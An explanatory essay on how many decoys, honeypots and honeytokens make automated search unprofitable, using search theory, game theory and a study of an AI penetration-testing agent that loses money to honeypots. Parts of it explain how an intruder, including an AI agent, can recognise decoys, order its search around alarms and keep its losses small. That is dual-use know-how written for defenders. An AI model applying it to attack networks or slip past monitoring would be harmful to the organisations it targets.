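# How many decoys, and how lifelike, make exhaustive automated search unprofitable

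## What a decoy does to a search

A decoy is an object with no real use that a defender places so that a searcher will mistake it for a target. Navies have floated decoys to draw search aircraft away from submarines, and security teams plant them in computer networks to mislead intruders. The number a defender needs depends mostly on how much effort the searcher needs to check a candidate and on what happens when the searcher interacts with a decoy.

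Take a company that keeps its administrators' passwords on one machine, a credential store. An intruder has a foothold in the company's network and runs a program there to find the store. The company has added 99 other machines that look identical from outside. To learn whether a machine is real, the program has to connect to it and try to read from it, which makes one inspection. Suppose an inspection costs the intruder one cent of computing and the passwords are worth $10,000. (Both figures are invented for the arithmetic.)

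If the decoys are passive, the program opens machines one after another and finds the store after about 50 tries on average. The 99 decoys cost the intruder roughly half a dollar. The company would need around two million decoys to make the average search cost as much as the passwords are worth.

Now suppose each decoy carries an alarm, and the company cuts the store off from the network as soon as anything touches a decoy. The program then gets the passwords only if it opens the store first, a chance of 1 in 100. The same 99 decoys now reduce the intruder's expected takings from $10,000 to $100. If the intruder also loses the foothold when the alarm goes off, and regaining one would cost $200, the search loses money on average.

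A time-cost decoy harms a searcher only by using up inspections. Each one adds about half an inspection to the average search, so the number needed to make the search unprofitable grows with the value of the prize divided by the cost of an inspection. That ratio is enormous when an inspection costs a cent. An alarm decoy exposes or stops the searcher on contact, so its effect hardly depends on the inspection cost. It depends instead on how much the searcher stands to lose by touching a decoy, which is why tens of alarm decoys can make a search unprofitable when it would take millions of time-cost decoys to do the same.

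### Honeypots, honeytokens and the problem of being recognised

In computer security the usual decoy is a honeypot, a computer or service set up to record anyone who interacts with it. A network of honeypots is a honeynet. A honeytoken, or canary, is a decoy piece of data, such as a fake password, whose use raises an alarm. Augusto Paes de Barros coined the word "honeytoken" on a mailing list in 2003, according to Symantec's *Honeytokens* (2003). The practice is much older, and map-makers are said to have drawn invented roads to catch competitors who copied their maps.

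One of Symantec's examples resembles the credential store. A security team plants an email in a finance chief's mailbox that appears to come from the help desk and contains a login and password for a financial server. The server is a honeypot that no employee has a reason to connect to, so anyone who tries the login has probably been reading the chief's mail. If the team plants a different login in each executive's mailbox, the login used also identifies which mailbox the intruder has read. The team doesn't need a model of what an attack looks like, because almost any contact with the decoy is suspicious. A confused employee can also set off the alarm, so someone has to check.

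Defenders use the same decoys for both kinds of harm. In *SoK*, a survey of honeypots built on large language models, Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) list both keeping attackers busy and discovering break-ins sooner as purposes. Their example of a decoy that only consumes time is a web of AI-generated pages that the internet company Cloudflare serves to unwelcome scraping programs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre classifies decoys differently. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to know how your business is using honeypots*, the centre uses "tripwires" for decoys that reveal an intruder's presence, including honeytokens, and reserves "honeypots" for systems that let defenders watch an intruder's methods. Because a honeypot in the broader sense can waste an attacker's time or reveal a break-in, the label is a poor guide to how many decoys a defender needs.

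A decoy has these effects only if the searcher mistakes it for the real thing. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a manual for planning rescues at sea, treats detecting an object and recognising it as the thing sought as separate steps. The International Ice Patrol, for instance, flies a radar that picks up ships as well as icebergs. Its operators compute each object's course and speed from overlapping sweeps and rule out the ships without seeing them. The ships are false targets, but they add little work because the patrol can easily rule them out by their movement.

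Fidelity is how closely a decoy resembles a real target to a given searcher. It depends on the searcher because a machine that fools a quick scan may not fool a program that logs in and runs commands. The recognition rate is the share of decoys that a searcher correctly identifies before losing anything to them. The rest are effective decoys. If the intruder's program can pick out 90 of the 99 fake machines by a clue it can check safely, such as an odd delay in their replies, nine effective decoys remain, and its chance of reaching the store without an alarm rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

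A single signature can expose many decoys at once. Bridges and colleagues describe a project in which researchers wrote 20 signatures for the default replies of open-source honeypots and found more than 19,000 of these honeypots on the internet. Adding copies of a decoy that a signature already covers does not increase the effective number of decoys.

A searcher that filters out decoys also risks discarding a real target, an error called false rejection, because real machines have odd delays and stale files too. A program that avoids everything slightly suspicious will touch fewer decoys, but if it also skips the real store one time in five, it loses a fifth of its expected prize.

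### The theory of search

The mathematics for such problems comes from the hunt for German submarines in the Second World War. In April 1942 the US Navy took on a small group of civilian scientists, later known as the Operations Research Group, to study anti-submarine warfare. Morse, who led the group during the war, dates its first technical report, on the submarine search problem, to May of that year in *Search Theory* (1974). INFORMS's *Brief Biography* of the mathematician Bernard Koopman says he joined after Morse wrote to him that he should "quit theorizing at a distance". Koopman then developed much of the theory, which the Navy at first kept secret.

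The Operations Research Group soon gave up the idea that a searcher sees everything within some fixed range and nothing beyond it. Its *ORG Summary Report* (1945) explains that the Schnorchel, a breathing tube that let a submerged submarine run its diesel engines, was such a small radar target that it appeared on some sweeps of the beam and not on others. The group therefore measured the fraction of sweeps that produced a blip at each distance and based its search plans on that fraction.

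The theory that grew out of this work has three ingredients, which Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, sets out in their modern form:

- a prior, which gives the probability π(x) that the target is in place x before anyone looks;
- a detection function d(x, y), the probability of finding the target with an amount of effort y in place x, if it is there;
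- a budget, the total effort the searcher has.

If the searcher puts effort f(x) into each place x, its chance of success is the sum of π(x) × d(x, f(x)) over all places. The planner divides the budget to make this sum as large as possible. The US Coast Guard's rescue-planning software is still based on this calculation.

The best division of search effort can leave most of the area unsearched. In a worked example from Morse, the target has a 40% chance of lying in one fifth of the area and a 60% chance of lying in the rest. If the searcher's total effort would cover less than about a quarter of the whole area, the best plan puts all of it into the small part, even though the target is more likely to be in the large part. A defender can therefore hide things in the places that a searcher with limited effort leaves out.

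Search theorists first studied false targets as a nuisance. Morse calls them ghosts and sorts them by how much work they make for the searcher. An operator can often quickly dismiss those caused by equipment faults. A sunken wreck takes time to check, but the searcher can then mark it on a map and never check it again. A whale or a friendly ship moves, so every new contact needs a new check. Roughly speaking, all ghosts dilute the search effort. Exact solutions existed for only a few simple cases when Morse wrote.

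German submarines also created false radar contacts on purpose, by releasing metal-coated balloons and setting out buoys carrying radar reflectors, especially in the Bay of Biscay off France and Spain. A US Navy study, *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*, judged that enough of them might cause "serious waste of search time and effort". It also records at least one case in which a submarine torpedoed an American ship that had come to investigate a decoy. On the whole, though, the decoys did poorly. Most made too small a radar target for aircraft to notice, and a careful operator could tell a drifting balloon or a stationary buoy from a submarine by its motion. A decoy wastes no search time if no searcher notices it, so a lifelike decoy has to be as conspicuous as the real thing.

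### A searcher that can check everything

The wartime theory assumed crews in aircraft and ships, for whom searching was, in the words of the U.S. Coast Guard manual, "arduous, time consuming, and expensive". An exhaustive automated adversary, such as the intruder's program, can check most or all candidates because each inspection takes little effort, many run in parallel, and the results are stored. It also does not tire, and each of these properties removes an assumption that used to help the defender.

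Cheap inspections remove the tight budget. A program that can afford to open all 100 machines has no reason to leave any out, so hiding the store in an unlikely place only delays it. Hong proves a version of this for the standard optimal plan: however wrong the searcher's initial beliefs about where to look, its true chance of finding the target approaches certainty as the search goes on. (The beliefs do have to give the true location some probability.)

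A hundred copies of the search program, running in parallel, can open a hundred machines in the time one copy needs to open one. The total work stays the same, but the defender loses the delay, which is often what the decoys were meant to provide. If the company responds to an alarm only by disconnecting the copy that set it off, the other 99 keep searching, so the alarm has to trigger protection of the store itself or threaten something that all the copies share.

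A program with perfect memory never wastes time searching the same place twice. Morse compares a random search, which covers some ground more than once, with an orderly one that covers everything exactly once. With just enough effort to cover the whole area, the orderly search is certain to succeed, while the random one has a 63% chance. People tend to search randomly. When someone scans unsorted shelves for a book at 100 to 200 titles a minute, the chance of having found it after t minutes is about 1 − e^(−ρt/N), where ρ is the scanning rate and N the number of books. For 3,000 books at 150 a minute, that is 63% after twenty minutes and 86% after forty. A program checking 3,000 machines at the same rate, with a list of those it had opened, would finish in twenty minutes. Memory also means that a stationary decoy, like Morse's sunken wrecks, needs checking only once, and that one check serves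 every copy of the program.

A program that runs until its list is empty does not tire, so decoys cannot discourage it into stopping early. With human searchers, that discouragement can help a defender more than the decoys' direct effect. The Navy's radar history has an example, though it involves a detector rather than a decoy. Late in 1943 Allied airmen learned that submarines had begun to carry receivers that could pick up their radar. Morale fell, and several squadrons switched their radar off. According to *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*, this was a mistake. On night flights over the Bay of Biscay, the receivers had cut sightings by 69% at most, and under most conditions crews could still search several times as much sea with radar as with the naked eye.

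Real attackers only approximate this description. Bridges and colleagues divide them into scripted programs, agents driven by large language models, and skilled humans. Each step a language-model agent takes costs money, and Bridges and colleagues think decoys could be used deliberately to raise that cost, so even a cheap search need not be free. Nothing on the list makes a program better at telling a decoy from the store, so it can still mistake one for the other and set off an alarm.

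### The contest as a game

The prior in the wartime theory treats the target's location as a matter of chance. But a defender who expects a search will choose the hiding place with the searcher in mind, and the searcher will try to anticipate that choice. Game theory models this mutual guessing. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing at random with fixed probabilities, so that an opponent who knows the rule still cannot predict the choice.

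The 100 machines are a small example of a game in which an intruder tries to find the store in as few inspections as possible and the company tries to make the search take as many as possible. If the company always puts the store on the first machine, an intruder who learns of the habit needs one inspection. If it picks the machine at random, every order of search takes 50.5 inspections on average, even if the intruder knows the company's method. The intruder can guarantee the same average, wherever the store is, by inspecting the machines in random order. Neither side can improve on 50.5 against a competent opponent, and this average is called the value of the game.

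Money complicates this a little. The cent that an intruder spends on an inspection does not go to the company, and the company pays for its decoys whether or not anyone attacks, so the full contest is not exactly zero-sum. To find out whether a search pays, it is enough to look at the searcher's side of the account:

expected profit = V × (chance of getting the target) − c × (expected number of inspections) − L × (chance of exposure)

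Here V is the value of the target to the searcher, c is the cost of one inspection and L is the loss the searcher suffers if a decoy exposes it. All three quantities in brackets depend on the number of decoys and on their fidelity. Fidelity affects them through the recognition rate and false rejections. The break-even number is the number of decoys at which the expected profit falls to zero.

Beyond that number, a searcher that weighs its costs should not search. A searcher may still go ahead if it misjudges the odds or if somebody else is paying for the computing. Time-cost decoys will make it spend more than the passwords are worth, but it will still get them. If there are instead 99 alarm decoys that it cannot recognise, it will fail 99 times in 100.

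## How many decoys it takes when each one only costs time

The break-even number for time-cost decoys follows from a short calculation. One target sits among D decoys that the searcher cannot tell from it, and the searcher opens them in any order it likes. Each decoy is as likely to come before the target in that order as after it. On average, then, the searcher opens half of the decoys and then the target, which makes (D + 2)/2 inspections. No alarm goes off and the search always succeeds, so the searcher's account has only two entries:

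expected profit = V − c × (D + 2)/2

This falls to zero when

D = 2V/c − 2

If a password is worth $10,000 and each inspection costs one cent, the formula gives 1,999,998 decoys. Inspecting every candidate has to cost about twice what the target is worth, because on average the searcher pays only half that cost before finding the target.

A company may keep backups of its credential store, and an intruder needs only one copy, whether a backup or the original. If R of the N objects are real targets, each decoy has a 1/(R + 1) chance of coming before all of them. The searcher therefore opens an average of (N − R)/(R + 1) decoys before reaching a real target, or (N + 1)/(R + 1) objects including that target. The break-even number of decoys becomes (R + 1)(V/c − 1), so a company with a store and three backups needs two and a half times as many decoys as a company with only the store.

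Doubt about whether the store is there helps the defender, because a searcher has to check the whole list to find nothing. If q is the probability that the store is among the N candidates, the search breaks even at roughly N = 2qV/((2 − q)c). When the searcher is certain the store is there, this is the same as before. When it thinks the chance is 50%, the break-even number falls by two-thirds, from two million machines to about 667,000.

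### Why the searcher does not give up halfway

Suppose the company has put out two million decoys, and the intruder's program has opened a million machines without finding the store. The search has cost $10,000, which the intruder cannot get back. Searching the remaining million machines will cost about $5,000 on average, and the passwords are worth $10,000, so continuing the search is now more worthwhile than starting it was.

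Even a program that starts the search by mistake can reach a point where continuing is profitable. Searching among three million decoys loses money on average. But if the first million machines all turn out to be decoys, the rest of the search breaks even on average, and after further decoys it becomes profitable.

Nor does it help the searcher to try a sample and then stop. If it stops after at most m inspections, its expected profit is

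m × [V/N − c + c(m − 1)/(2N)]

The term in square brackets grows with m, so if a partial search makes money, a longer one makes more. The best plan is therefore always to inspect everything or nothing.

Ross (1968), in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, studied a more general problem, in which an object lies in one of several boxes and the searcher may quit at any time. Each search of box i costs c_i. If the object is there, the search finds it with probability α_i, and finding it earns a reward V_i. Ross proved that if the sum of c_i/(α_i V_i) over all boxes is less than 1, the searcher should keep searching until it finds the object, whatever it believes about the object's location.

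For N identical machines and inspections that never miss, that condition is N < V/c, which is about half the break-even number. Below V/c, every inspection is profitable on its own, because a 1 in N chance of winning V is worth more than c. Between V/c and 2V/c, the first inspection loses money on its own, and the search is worth starting only because each failure shortens the list. A searcher that judges one inspection at a time would therefore be deterred by about half as many decoys as one that plans ahead. Planning two steps ahead isn't always enough either. In Ross's two-box example, a searcher that considers only its next two searches would stop, although a plan of up to three searches makes a small profit.

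An exception arises when the target may be somewhere the searcher cannot look, such as on a machine with no network connection, and an inspection can miss it. Each failed pass through the list then makes it more likely that the target is out of reach, and at some point the searcher should give up. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* (Chew, 1973) shows that, under a condition on the penalty for giving up, the searcher can find the right moment to stop by considering as many searches ahead as there are locations.

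### Which candidate to inspect next

Real machines differ in how likely they are to hold the store and in how much they cost to inspect. The rule for this case comes from the statistician David Blackwell. The searcher should next inspect the site with the highest value of

p_i × α_i / c_i

where p_i is the current probability that the target is at site i. This is the chance of finding the target per dollar spent. After every failure the searcher updates the probabilities and applies the rule again.

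For example, suppose the intruder thinks the store is on one of ten servers, with a 5% chance for each, or on one of 500 office computers, with a 0.1% chance for each. A server costs $2 to inspect and an office computer costs one cent, so the chance of finding the store per dollar is 2.5% for a server and 10% for an office computer. The program should search all 500 office computers first, even though each server is fifty times as likely to hold the store.

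Ross proves the rule by comparing two neighbouring inspections, i and j. If the searcher takes i first and finds the target, it saves the cost of j, and vice versa. So i should go first when p_i α_i c_j is larger than p_j α_j c_i, that is, when i offers the better chance per dollar. Swapping any pair that is in the wrong order lowers the expected cost.

The rule affects how many decoys are needed because a decoy takes none of the searcher's time if it comes after the target in the search order. A company might buy decoys that take ten times as long to inspect as its real store. If the intruder can see the difference in advance and has no other reason to prefer the decoys, it will leave them until last and find the store without opening any. The formula for D assumes that the searcher has no reason to check some machines before others, for example because the defender hid the target at random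 among identical machines.

*Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (Clarkson and Lin, 2023) gives a formula that can be used to work out the effect of inspections that miss. A searcher that goes round N identical places in a fixed cycle needs on average about N/2 + N(1 − α)/α inspections, where α is the chance that an inspection of the real target finds it. If one in five such inspections misses, the average is 0.75N, which is 50% more than with perfect inspections, so the defender needs about a third fewer decoys. This assumes that each new look has the same chance of success as the last, but a program that misreads the target once for some fixed reason may misread it every time.

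### What search theorists learned about false targets

Blackwell's rule takes it for granted that whatever the searcher detects is the target. In many searches a quick scan produces contacts, and the searcher has to check each of them more closely. Kress, Lin and Szechtman (2008), in *Optimal discrete search with imperfect specificity*, extended the rule to this case, with the example of a hostage hidden in a city. A sensor scans the city block by block, and a rescue team visits any address that the sensor reports. The searcher should now choose the block with the highest value of

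p_i × α_i / (c_i + q_i C_i)

where q_i is the probability that the sensor reports something in a block that does not hold the hostage, and C_i is the time the team needs to clear that block. For the break-even formula, it follows that c has to cover everything it costs to get rid of a decoy. That means the scan and, if the decoy passes it, the closer check as well.

Danskin (1962), in *A Theory of Reconnaissance*, already treated false targets as something an opponent deploys. One side divides its reconnaissance flights among regions that contain targets and decoys, trying to gain as much information, as defined in communication theory, as possible. Under Danskin's assumptions, the first flights over a region bring increasing returns and later ones diminishing returns. In the paper's second part, the other side tries to cause as much confusion as it can on a fixed budget, while keeping at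 least a minimum of real weapons. Danskin solved one special case and proved that the general game has a solution in mixed strategies.

The information needed to single out one machine is a poor guide to the break-even number of decoys, though. It is about 6.6 bits for one machine among 100 and about 20 bits for one among a million, so it triples while the number of inspections grows ten-thousandfold.

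Dobbie (1974), in *Search Procedures in the Presence of False Contacts*, credits Stone and Stanshine with the first serious attempt at a theory of search with false targets. In their model, the false contacts come from real objects that, like Morse's sunken wrecks, need checking only once. The number of these objects follows a Poisson distribution, which describes things scattered independently of one another. According to the summary in McCray (2017), *Optimal Semi-Adaptive Search with False Targets*, the best policy in that model is to investigate each contact immediately and continue until it is identified. This result holds if the real target takes at least as long to identify as a false one.

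Dobbie pointed out that much depends on the Poisson assumption. Under it, the searcher learns nothing from finding a decoy about how many are left, and makes progress only by covering ground. If the searcher knows instead that there are 99 decoys, each find leaves one fewer, and the best plan generally changes with the number found. Such plans are very hard to compute, and the only fully adaptive one McCray could find in the literature was Dobbie's own, for two locations and a single false target.

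Searchers can still gain a lot from rougher methods. McCray simulated timed searches for an object among 15 to 20 false targets. The searcher succeeded in 51% of runs with a plan fixed in advance, and in 68% when recalculating the plan at intervals. Success rose to 80% when the searcher also used the positions of the false targets to estimate where the object was. That improvement depended on the scenario, a crashed airliner whose debris lay around the flight recorder. But decoys clustered around the thing they protect would help a searcher in the same way.

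In all of these models, a searcher that investigates a decoy loses some time and carries on. Kalbaugh (1993), in *Optimal Search Density for a Stationary Target Among Stationary False Targets*, instead considered a searcher that must decide immediately, on unreliable evidence, whether a contact is the target, and whose search ends if it decides yes. McCray compares this to a missile seeker choosing between a target and a decoy. As with alarm decoys, a lower cost per look does not protect the seeker from committing to a decoy. Kress and colleagues get a similar result for rescue missions that are very slow and risky. There the searcher should maximise the chance that its first detection is true, and the cost of scanning no longer affects the order of search.

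### What an AI attacker pays for a decoy

These theories don't specify how much an inspection costs. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) measured this for AI attackers. An AI agent tried to break into as many genuine machines as it could from a pool of 20 in an isolated network. Twelve were genuine machines with deliberate weaknesses, and eight were honeypots. The agent ran on o3-mini, a relatively cheap OpenAI model from January 2025, with a budget of $1 to $5 for model calls. The honeypots only took up the agent's time.

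Without a stopping rule, the agent lost $0.50 on each honeypot it entered. A simple rule stopped it in half of the cases and reduced the average loss to $0.438. A more thorough check, which the agent ran after entering a machine, reduced the loss to $0.042.

The $0.50 at the top of this range is probably a spending limit, because the average under the simple rule is exactly what it would be if each attack the rule failed to stop cost $0.50. An agent with a higher limit might lose more. The $0.042 at the bottom comes from a testbed where Xie and colleagues had configured the honeypots differently from the genuine machines, in a way the thorough check could detect. The check made no mistakes there, but it might on another network. Neither figure includes the cost of running ordinary software tools.

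Xie and colleagues also compared three ways of allocating the budget. The agent picked machines at random, gave each machine an equal share, or followed a guided policy. The guided policy favoured machines that looked genuine and had serious weaknesses, and moved on from those that had already used a lot of the budget. Each entry in the table is the average number of genuine machines the agent confirmed over three runs.

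| Budget | Random choice | Equal shares | Guided policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $2 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| $3 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 2.33 |
| $4 | 1.66 | 2.33 | 2.66 |
| $5 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 3.66 |

The agent could break into only four of the twelve genuine machines, so four is the highest possible score. With three runs per entry, the smaller differences may well be due to chance.

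With a $5 budget, the agent spent only about 20 cents per run on honeypots under all three policies, and most of the rest on genuine machines. An agent that entered all eight honeypots would lose $4 with no stopping rule, but only 34 cents with the thorough check. So even when two in five machines were fake, an attacker that could tell when to leave would lose little money to them.

For passwords worth $10,000, the break-even formula gives about 40,000 decoys if the attacker loses $0.50 on each one, and about 476,000 if the loss is $0.042. The defender therefore needs about twelve times as many decoys against the better check. A cheaper model would also raise the number, since cutting the price of an inspection tenfold would require ten times as many decoys.

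A decoy also has to look worth attacking. The agent first ran a quick scan that discarded machines with no known weakness, for $0.002 to $0.003 each. If the scan discards the decoys, the company needs about eight million of them.

### What the defender can afford

Each extra decoy adds c/2 to the intruder's expected cost. If the passwords are worth the same to both sides, decoys are worth buying only if each costs the company less than c/2. A theft usually costs the victim more than it earns the intruder, so the company can usually spend more. If the theft would cost the company B, it can spend up to about cB/(2V) on each decoy. The table applies this to passwords worth $10,000 to the intruder.

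| Cost to the intruder per decoy | Decoys needed | Most the company can pay per decoy if the theft would cost it $10,000 | The same if the theft would cost it $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 40,000 | $0.25 | $25 |
| $0.042 | 476,000 | $0.021 | $2.10 |
| $0.0025 | 8,000,000 | $0.00125 | $0.125 |

These limits assume that the theft is certain without the decoys. If the chance of an attack during the decoys' lifetime is only one in ten, the limits fall by a factor of ten. They also apply to the whole cost of a decoy, including upkeep. A rented virtual machine typically costs a few dollars a month, so a network of decoy machines would be hard to justify even in the top row.

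Using half as many decoys gives less than half the protection, because the search is still profitable. With 20,000 decoys that each cost $0.50 to check, the intruder spends about $5,000 on average, takes the passwords and is still $5,000 ahead.

Lin and Washburn (2010), in *The Effect of Decoys in IED Warfare*, found a similar pattern in a model of insurgents who plant fake roadside bombs among real ones. The fakes do no damage but waste the time of the patrols that clear the roads. In one numerical example, a fake costs a quarter as much as a real bomb, and the insurgents do best by spending half their budget on fakes. That is just enough to keep the patrols permanently busy, and it raises total damage about a quarter above what real bombs alone would do. If a fake costs a third as much, the insurgents do best with no fakes at all. The exact fractions depend on invented inputs, but in both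 cases the best choice is either to saturate the patrols or to use no fakes.

The fakes can work in this model because the patrols have limited hours. A computer intruder may also have limited time. Hong's proof that a search eventually succeeds assumes unlimited time, but a real intruder may expect the company to discover its foothold within a day. If the intruder can inspect 1,000 machines before then, 9,999 decoys limit its chance of finding the real store to 10%, however valuable the passwords are. The limit on inspections has to apply to all copies of the program together, for instance through a cap on the total connections the network allows.

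Decoys that only take up time can also be worthwhile when the prize is small, as it is for attackers who work through thousands of organisations and expect only a few dollars from each. If a network is worth $5 to such an attacker, 18 decoys are enough at $0.50 per inspection, and 236 at $0.042. This helps the defender even if the attacker could still succeed, because the attacker can make more money elsewhere.

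When the target is valuable and the searcher has no deadline, decoys must cost almost nothing to make. Fake files, database records and passwords come much closer to this than fake machines, since a program can generate 40,000 of them for very little. The difficulty is making each one take as long to check as a fake machine, with no pattern the searcher could use to identify them all.

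## How many decoys it takes when touching one raises an alarm

An alarm decoy can end a search at the first contact, so it doesn't need to take long to check. Suppose a company has one credential store, k alarm decoys and any number of ordinary machines. An intruder's program cannot tell them apart and opens them one at a time, and the search ends as soon as it touches a decoy. Opening an ordinary machine makes no difference, so the outcome depends only on whether the program comes to the store before it comes to any decoy. If the company has placed the store at random, the store and the k decoys are all equally likely to come first, so

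chance of reaching the store = 1/(k + 1)

Nine decoys cut the intruder's chance to 10%, and 99 cut it to 1%. The number of ordinary machines doesn't affect this chance, so a company with 10,000 office computers needs no more alarm decoys than a company with 100. The same odds apply to honeywords, which are fake passwords stored beside a user's real one, if a thief has only one guess.

If inspections are free and an alarm costs the intruder L, then

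expected profit = V/(k + 1) − L × k/(k + 1) = (V − kL)/(k + 1)

The attacker's expected profit is negative once the number of decoys, k, exceeds V/L, where V is the value of the target and L is the cost of replacing a lost foothold. For passwords worth $10,000 and a foothold that costs $200 to replace, the attacker breaks even at 50 decoys. If decoys only took up the attacker's time, at a cent per inspection, the break-even number would be two million. Fifty rented virtual machines cost a few hundred dollars a month at most, so a company can afford them.

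Charging for inspections barely changes the result. With 50 decoys and 1,000 ordinary machines, the program opens about 20 machines on average before it reaches either the store or a decoy. At a cent each, the inspections cost the intruder about 20 cents.

Safely opening ordinary machines doesn't make it more attractive to continue, whereas failures in a search among time-cost decoys do. A program that has safely opened 900 ordinary machines still has 50 decoys ahead of it and the same 1 in 51 chance of success, so a search that was a bad bet at the start is still a bad bet.

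### More than one real target

If the company keeps R copies of the store and the intruder needs only one, the chance of success rises to R/(R + k). The break-even number of decoys becomes RV/L, or V/L for each real copy. A store with three backups has four copies, so it needs 200 decoys rather than 50.

Pawlick and Zhu's *Deception by Design* (2015) arrives at the same ratio in a game where an attacker decides whether to attack or leave each system in a network. In their example, the attacker gains 15 by compromising a real system and loses 22 by attacking a honeypot. The attacker should withdraw from every system once there are more than 15/22 honeypots per real system, which means honeypots make up more than about 41% of the network.

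The defender's average payoff rises sharply at that point. In the example, the defender gains 1 for each real system left alone and 5 for each attack on a honeypot, and loses 10 for each real system compromised. With 40% honeypots, the attacker attacks everything and the defender loses an average of 4 per system. With 41%, the attacker withdraws and the defender gains about 0.6 per system. But the attacker would then lose less than 0.2 per system by attacking, and Pawlick and Zhu warn that a malicious attacker might accept a small loss to inflict a large one, so a defender should add some decoys beyond the break-even number.

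Alarm decoys work much better when the intruder needs several targets. With three real machines and two decoys, an intruder that needs all three real machines must reach them before touching either decoy, and only one in ten possible orders allows this. An intruder that needs just one real machine succeeds 60% of the time.

*Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (Reti, Elzer and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough check on these fractions. It simulated a network with three valuable machines, where an attacker that broke into a honeypot lost immediately. Without honeypots, an attacker that picked machines at random took at least one valuable machine in 82% of runs and all three in 41%. It fell short in the other runs because it ran out of moves. Two honeypots reduced these figures to 55% and 5%, or about 67% and 12% of their original values, compared with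 the 60% and 10% that the simple theory predicts.

A company can lower an intruder's chance of getting a secret without touching a decoy by splitting the secret across several machines. With ten decoys and the whole secret on one machine, the chance is 1 in 11. With the same ten decoys and a secret split into parts on three machines, all of which the intruder needs, the chance falls to 1 in 286.

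### An intruder that can afford to be caught

So far a single alarm has ended everything. Suppose instead that the intruder has A identities, such as stolen accounts or copies of its program on different machines, and an alarm costs it only one of them. If the copies share what they have learned, no decoy catches two of them. The intruder then succeeds unless A decoys come before the store, so its chance is

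A/(k + 1)

for A up to k + 1. Ten identities against 99 decoys give a 10% chance, and 100 identities make success certain.

If copies don't share what they learn, ten of them have a combined chance of about 9.6% against 99 decoys, barely below the 10% they would have by sharing. Sharing matters much more for 100 copies, because it raises their chance from about 63% to 100%. A hundred unrelated intruders who each try once also have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, so a company that attracts many attackers can't treat a 1% chance per attack as safe.

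For the company, A is the number of alarms it takes to make it protect the store itself. If it moves or cuts off the store at the first alarm, A is 1 no matter how many copies the intruder runs.

### Alarms that sometimes fail

Suppose each contact with a decoy sets off an effective alarm only with probability a. The store is equally likely to have 0, 1, 2 or any number up to k decoys ahead of it, and the program gets past j decoys with probability (1 − a)^j. Averaging over all the positions gives

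chance of reaching the store = (1 − (1 − a)^(k+1)) / ((k + 1)a)

With 19 decoys and a = 0.5, the chance is 10%, compared with 5% for perfect alarms. When there are many decoys, the chance is close to 1/((k + 1)a), so halving the alarms' reliability has about the same effect as removing half the decoys. In the example with the $10,000 passwords and the $200 foothold, alarms that work half the time raise the break-even number of decoys from 50 to about 101.

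Decoys protect much less when their alarms are very unreliable. If only one contact in a hundred leads to a response, an intruder facing 99 decoys still succeeds 63% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the alarms fail independently. If the whole alarm system is down half the time, or nobody reads its messages at night, all the decoys fail together. The intruder's chance against 19 decoys is then 52.5%, and no number of extra decoys can bring it below 50%. A company in this position should repair the alarm system before it buys more decoys.

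Lidbetter (2019), in *Search and Rescue in the Face of Uncertain Threats*, solves a closely related game in which a rescuer searches several dangerous places for a hidden person and may be trapped in any of them, including the one where the person is. When all the places are equally dangerous, the rescuer's chance of success is the formula above multiplied by (1 − a), because searching the right place is also risky. With 19 decoys and a = 0.5, putting the same alarm on the real store would reduce the intruder's chance from 10% to 5%, as much as doubling the number of decoys would. This is hard in practice because employees use the real store, so the alarm has to distinguish them from an intruder.

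The risks may also differ from place to place. Lidbetter shows that the searcher should then go first to the place with the highest value of

x_i × p_i / (1 − p_i)

where x_i is the probability that the target is in place i and p_i is the probability of searching that place without being caught. Suppose one server has a 20% chance of holding the store and is 90% safe to open, while another has an 80% chance of holding it and is 50% safe. The intruder should open the safer server first, although it is four times less likely to hold the store. This gives a 54% chance of success, against 49% for the opposite order. A decoy that looks heavily monitored is therefore a poor decoy, since the intruder can leave it until last.

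### When there are many prizes

An intruder looking for a single store can stop once it finds that store, but in a network with many valuable files it has to decide when to stop, because looking for each additional file risks touching a decoy.

*A Search Game on a Hypergraph with Booby Traps* (Lidbetter and Lin, 2020) models this as a game with n boxes, each containing a known reward. The defender puts booby traps in k of the boxes, which then act as alarm decoys that look like prizes. The searcher knows how many traps there are but not where they are, and chooses a set of boxes to open. The searcher keeps all the rewards inside if none of the chosen boxes is trapped, and gets nothing otherwise.

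In the simplest version, the searcher may open only one box. One might expect it to favour the richest box, but the defender is most likely to have trapped that one. The solution is for the searcher to ignore boxes with very small rewards and choose among the t richest, opening each with a probability inversely proportional to its reward. This guarantees an expected reward of

(t − k) / (1/r_1 + 1/r_2 + … + 1/r_t)

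where r_1 to r_t are the rewards in those boxes, and the searcher picks the t that makes this largest. The defender traps box i with probability 1 − (value of the game)/r_i, which makes the remaining boxes equally attractive.

For example, suppose there are three boxes worth $6,000, $6,000 and $4,000, and one trap. If both sides play optimally, the searcher gains about $3,430 on average. The searcher should open the $4,000 box 43% of the time and each of the others 29% of the time. The defender should trap each $6,000 box with probability 43% and the $4,000 box with probability 14%. If the third box held only $1,000, the searcher should ignore it and open each of the others half the time.

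Now let the searcher open as many boxes as it likes, and let all the rewards be equal. The defender can do no better than to place the traps at random, so the searcher only has to choose a number of boxes, m. The probability that none of them is trapped is C(n − m, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k boxes out of n. The expected haul is m times this probability. Opening another box makes the haul larger if the searcher survives, but survival less likely. Lidbetter and Lin prove that the best number of boxes to open is

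m = (n − k)/(k + 1), rounded up

With 100 boxes and 10 traps, this is 90/11, or about 8.2, so the searcher should open nine. The table shows how quickly the odds worsen after that.

| Boxes opened | Chance of meeting no trap | Expected prizes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 58% | 2.9 |
| 9 | 37% | 3.3 |
| 20 | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| 50 | 0.06% | 0.03 |

Although 90 of the 100 boxes are safe, a searcher that plays perfectly leaves with about 3.3 prizes on average. Being able to open all 100 boxes doesn't raise that average.

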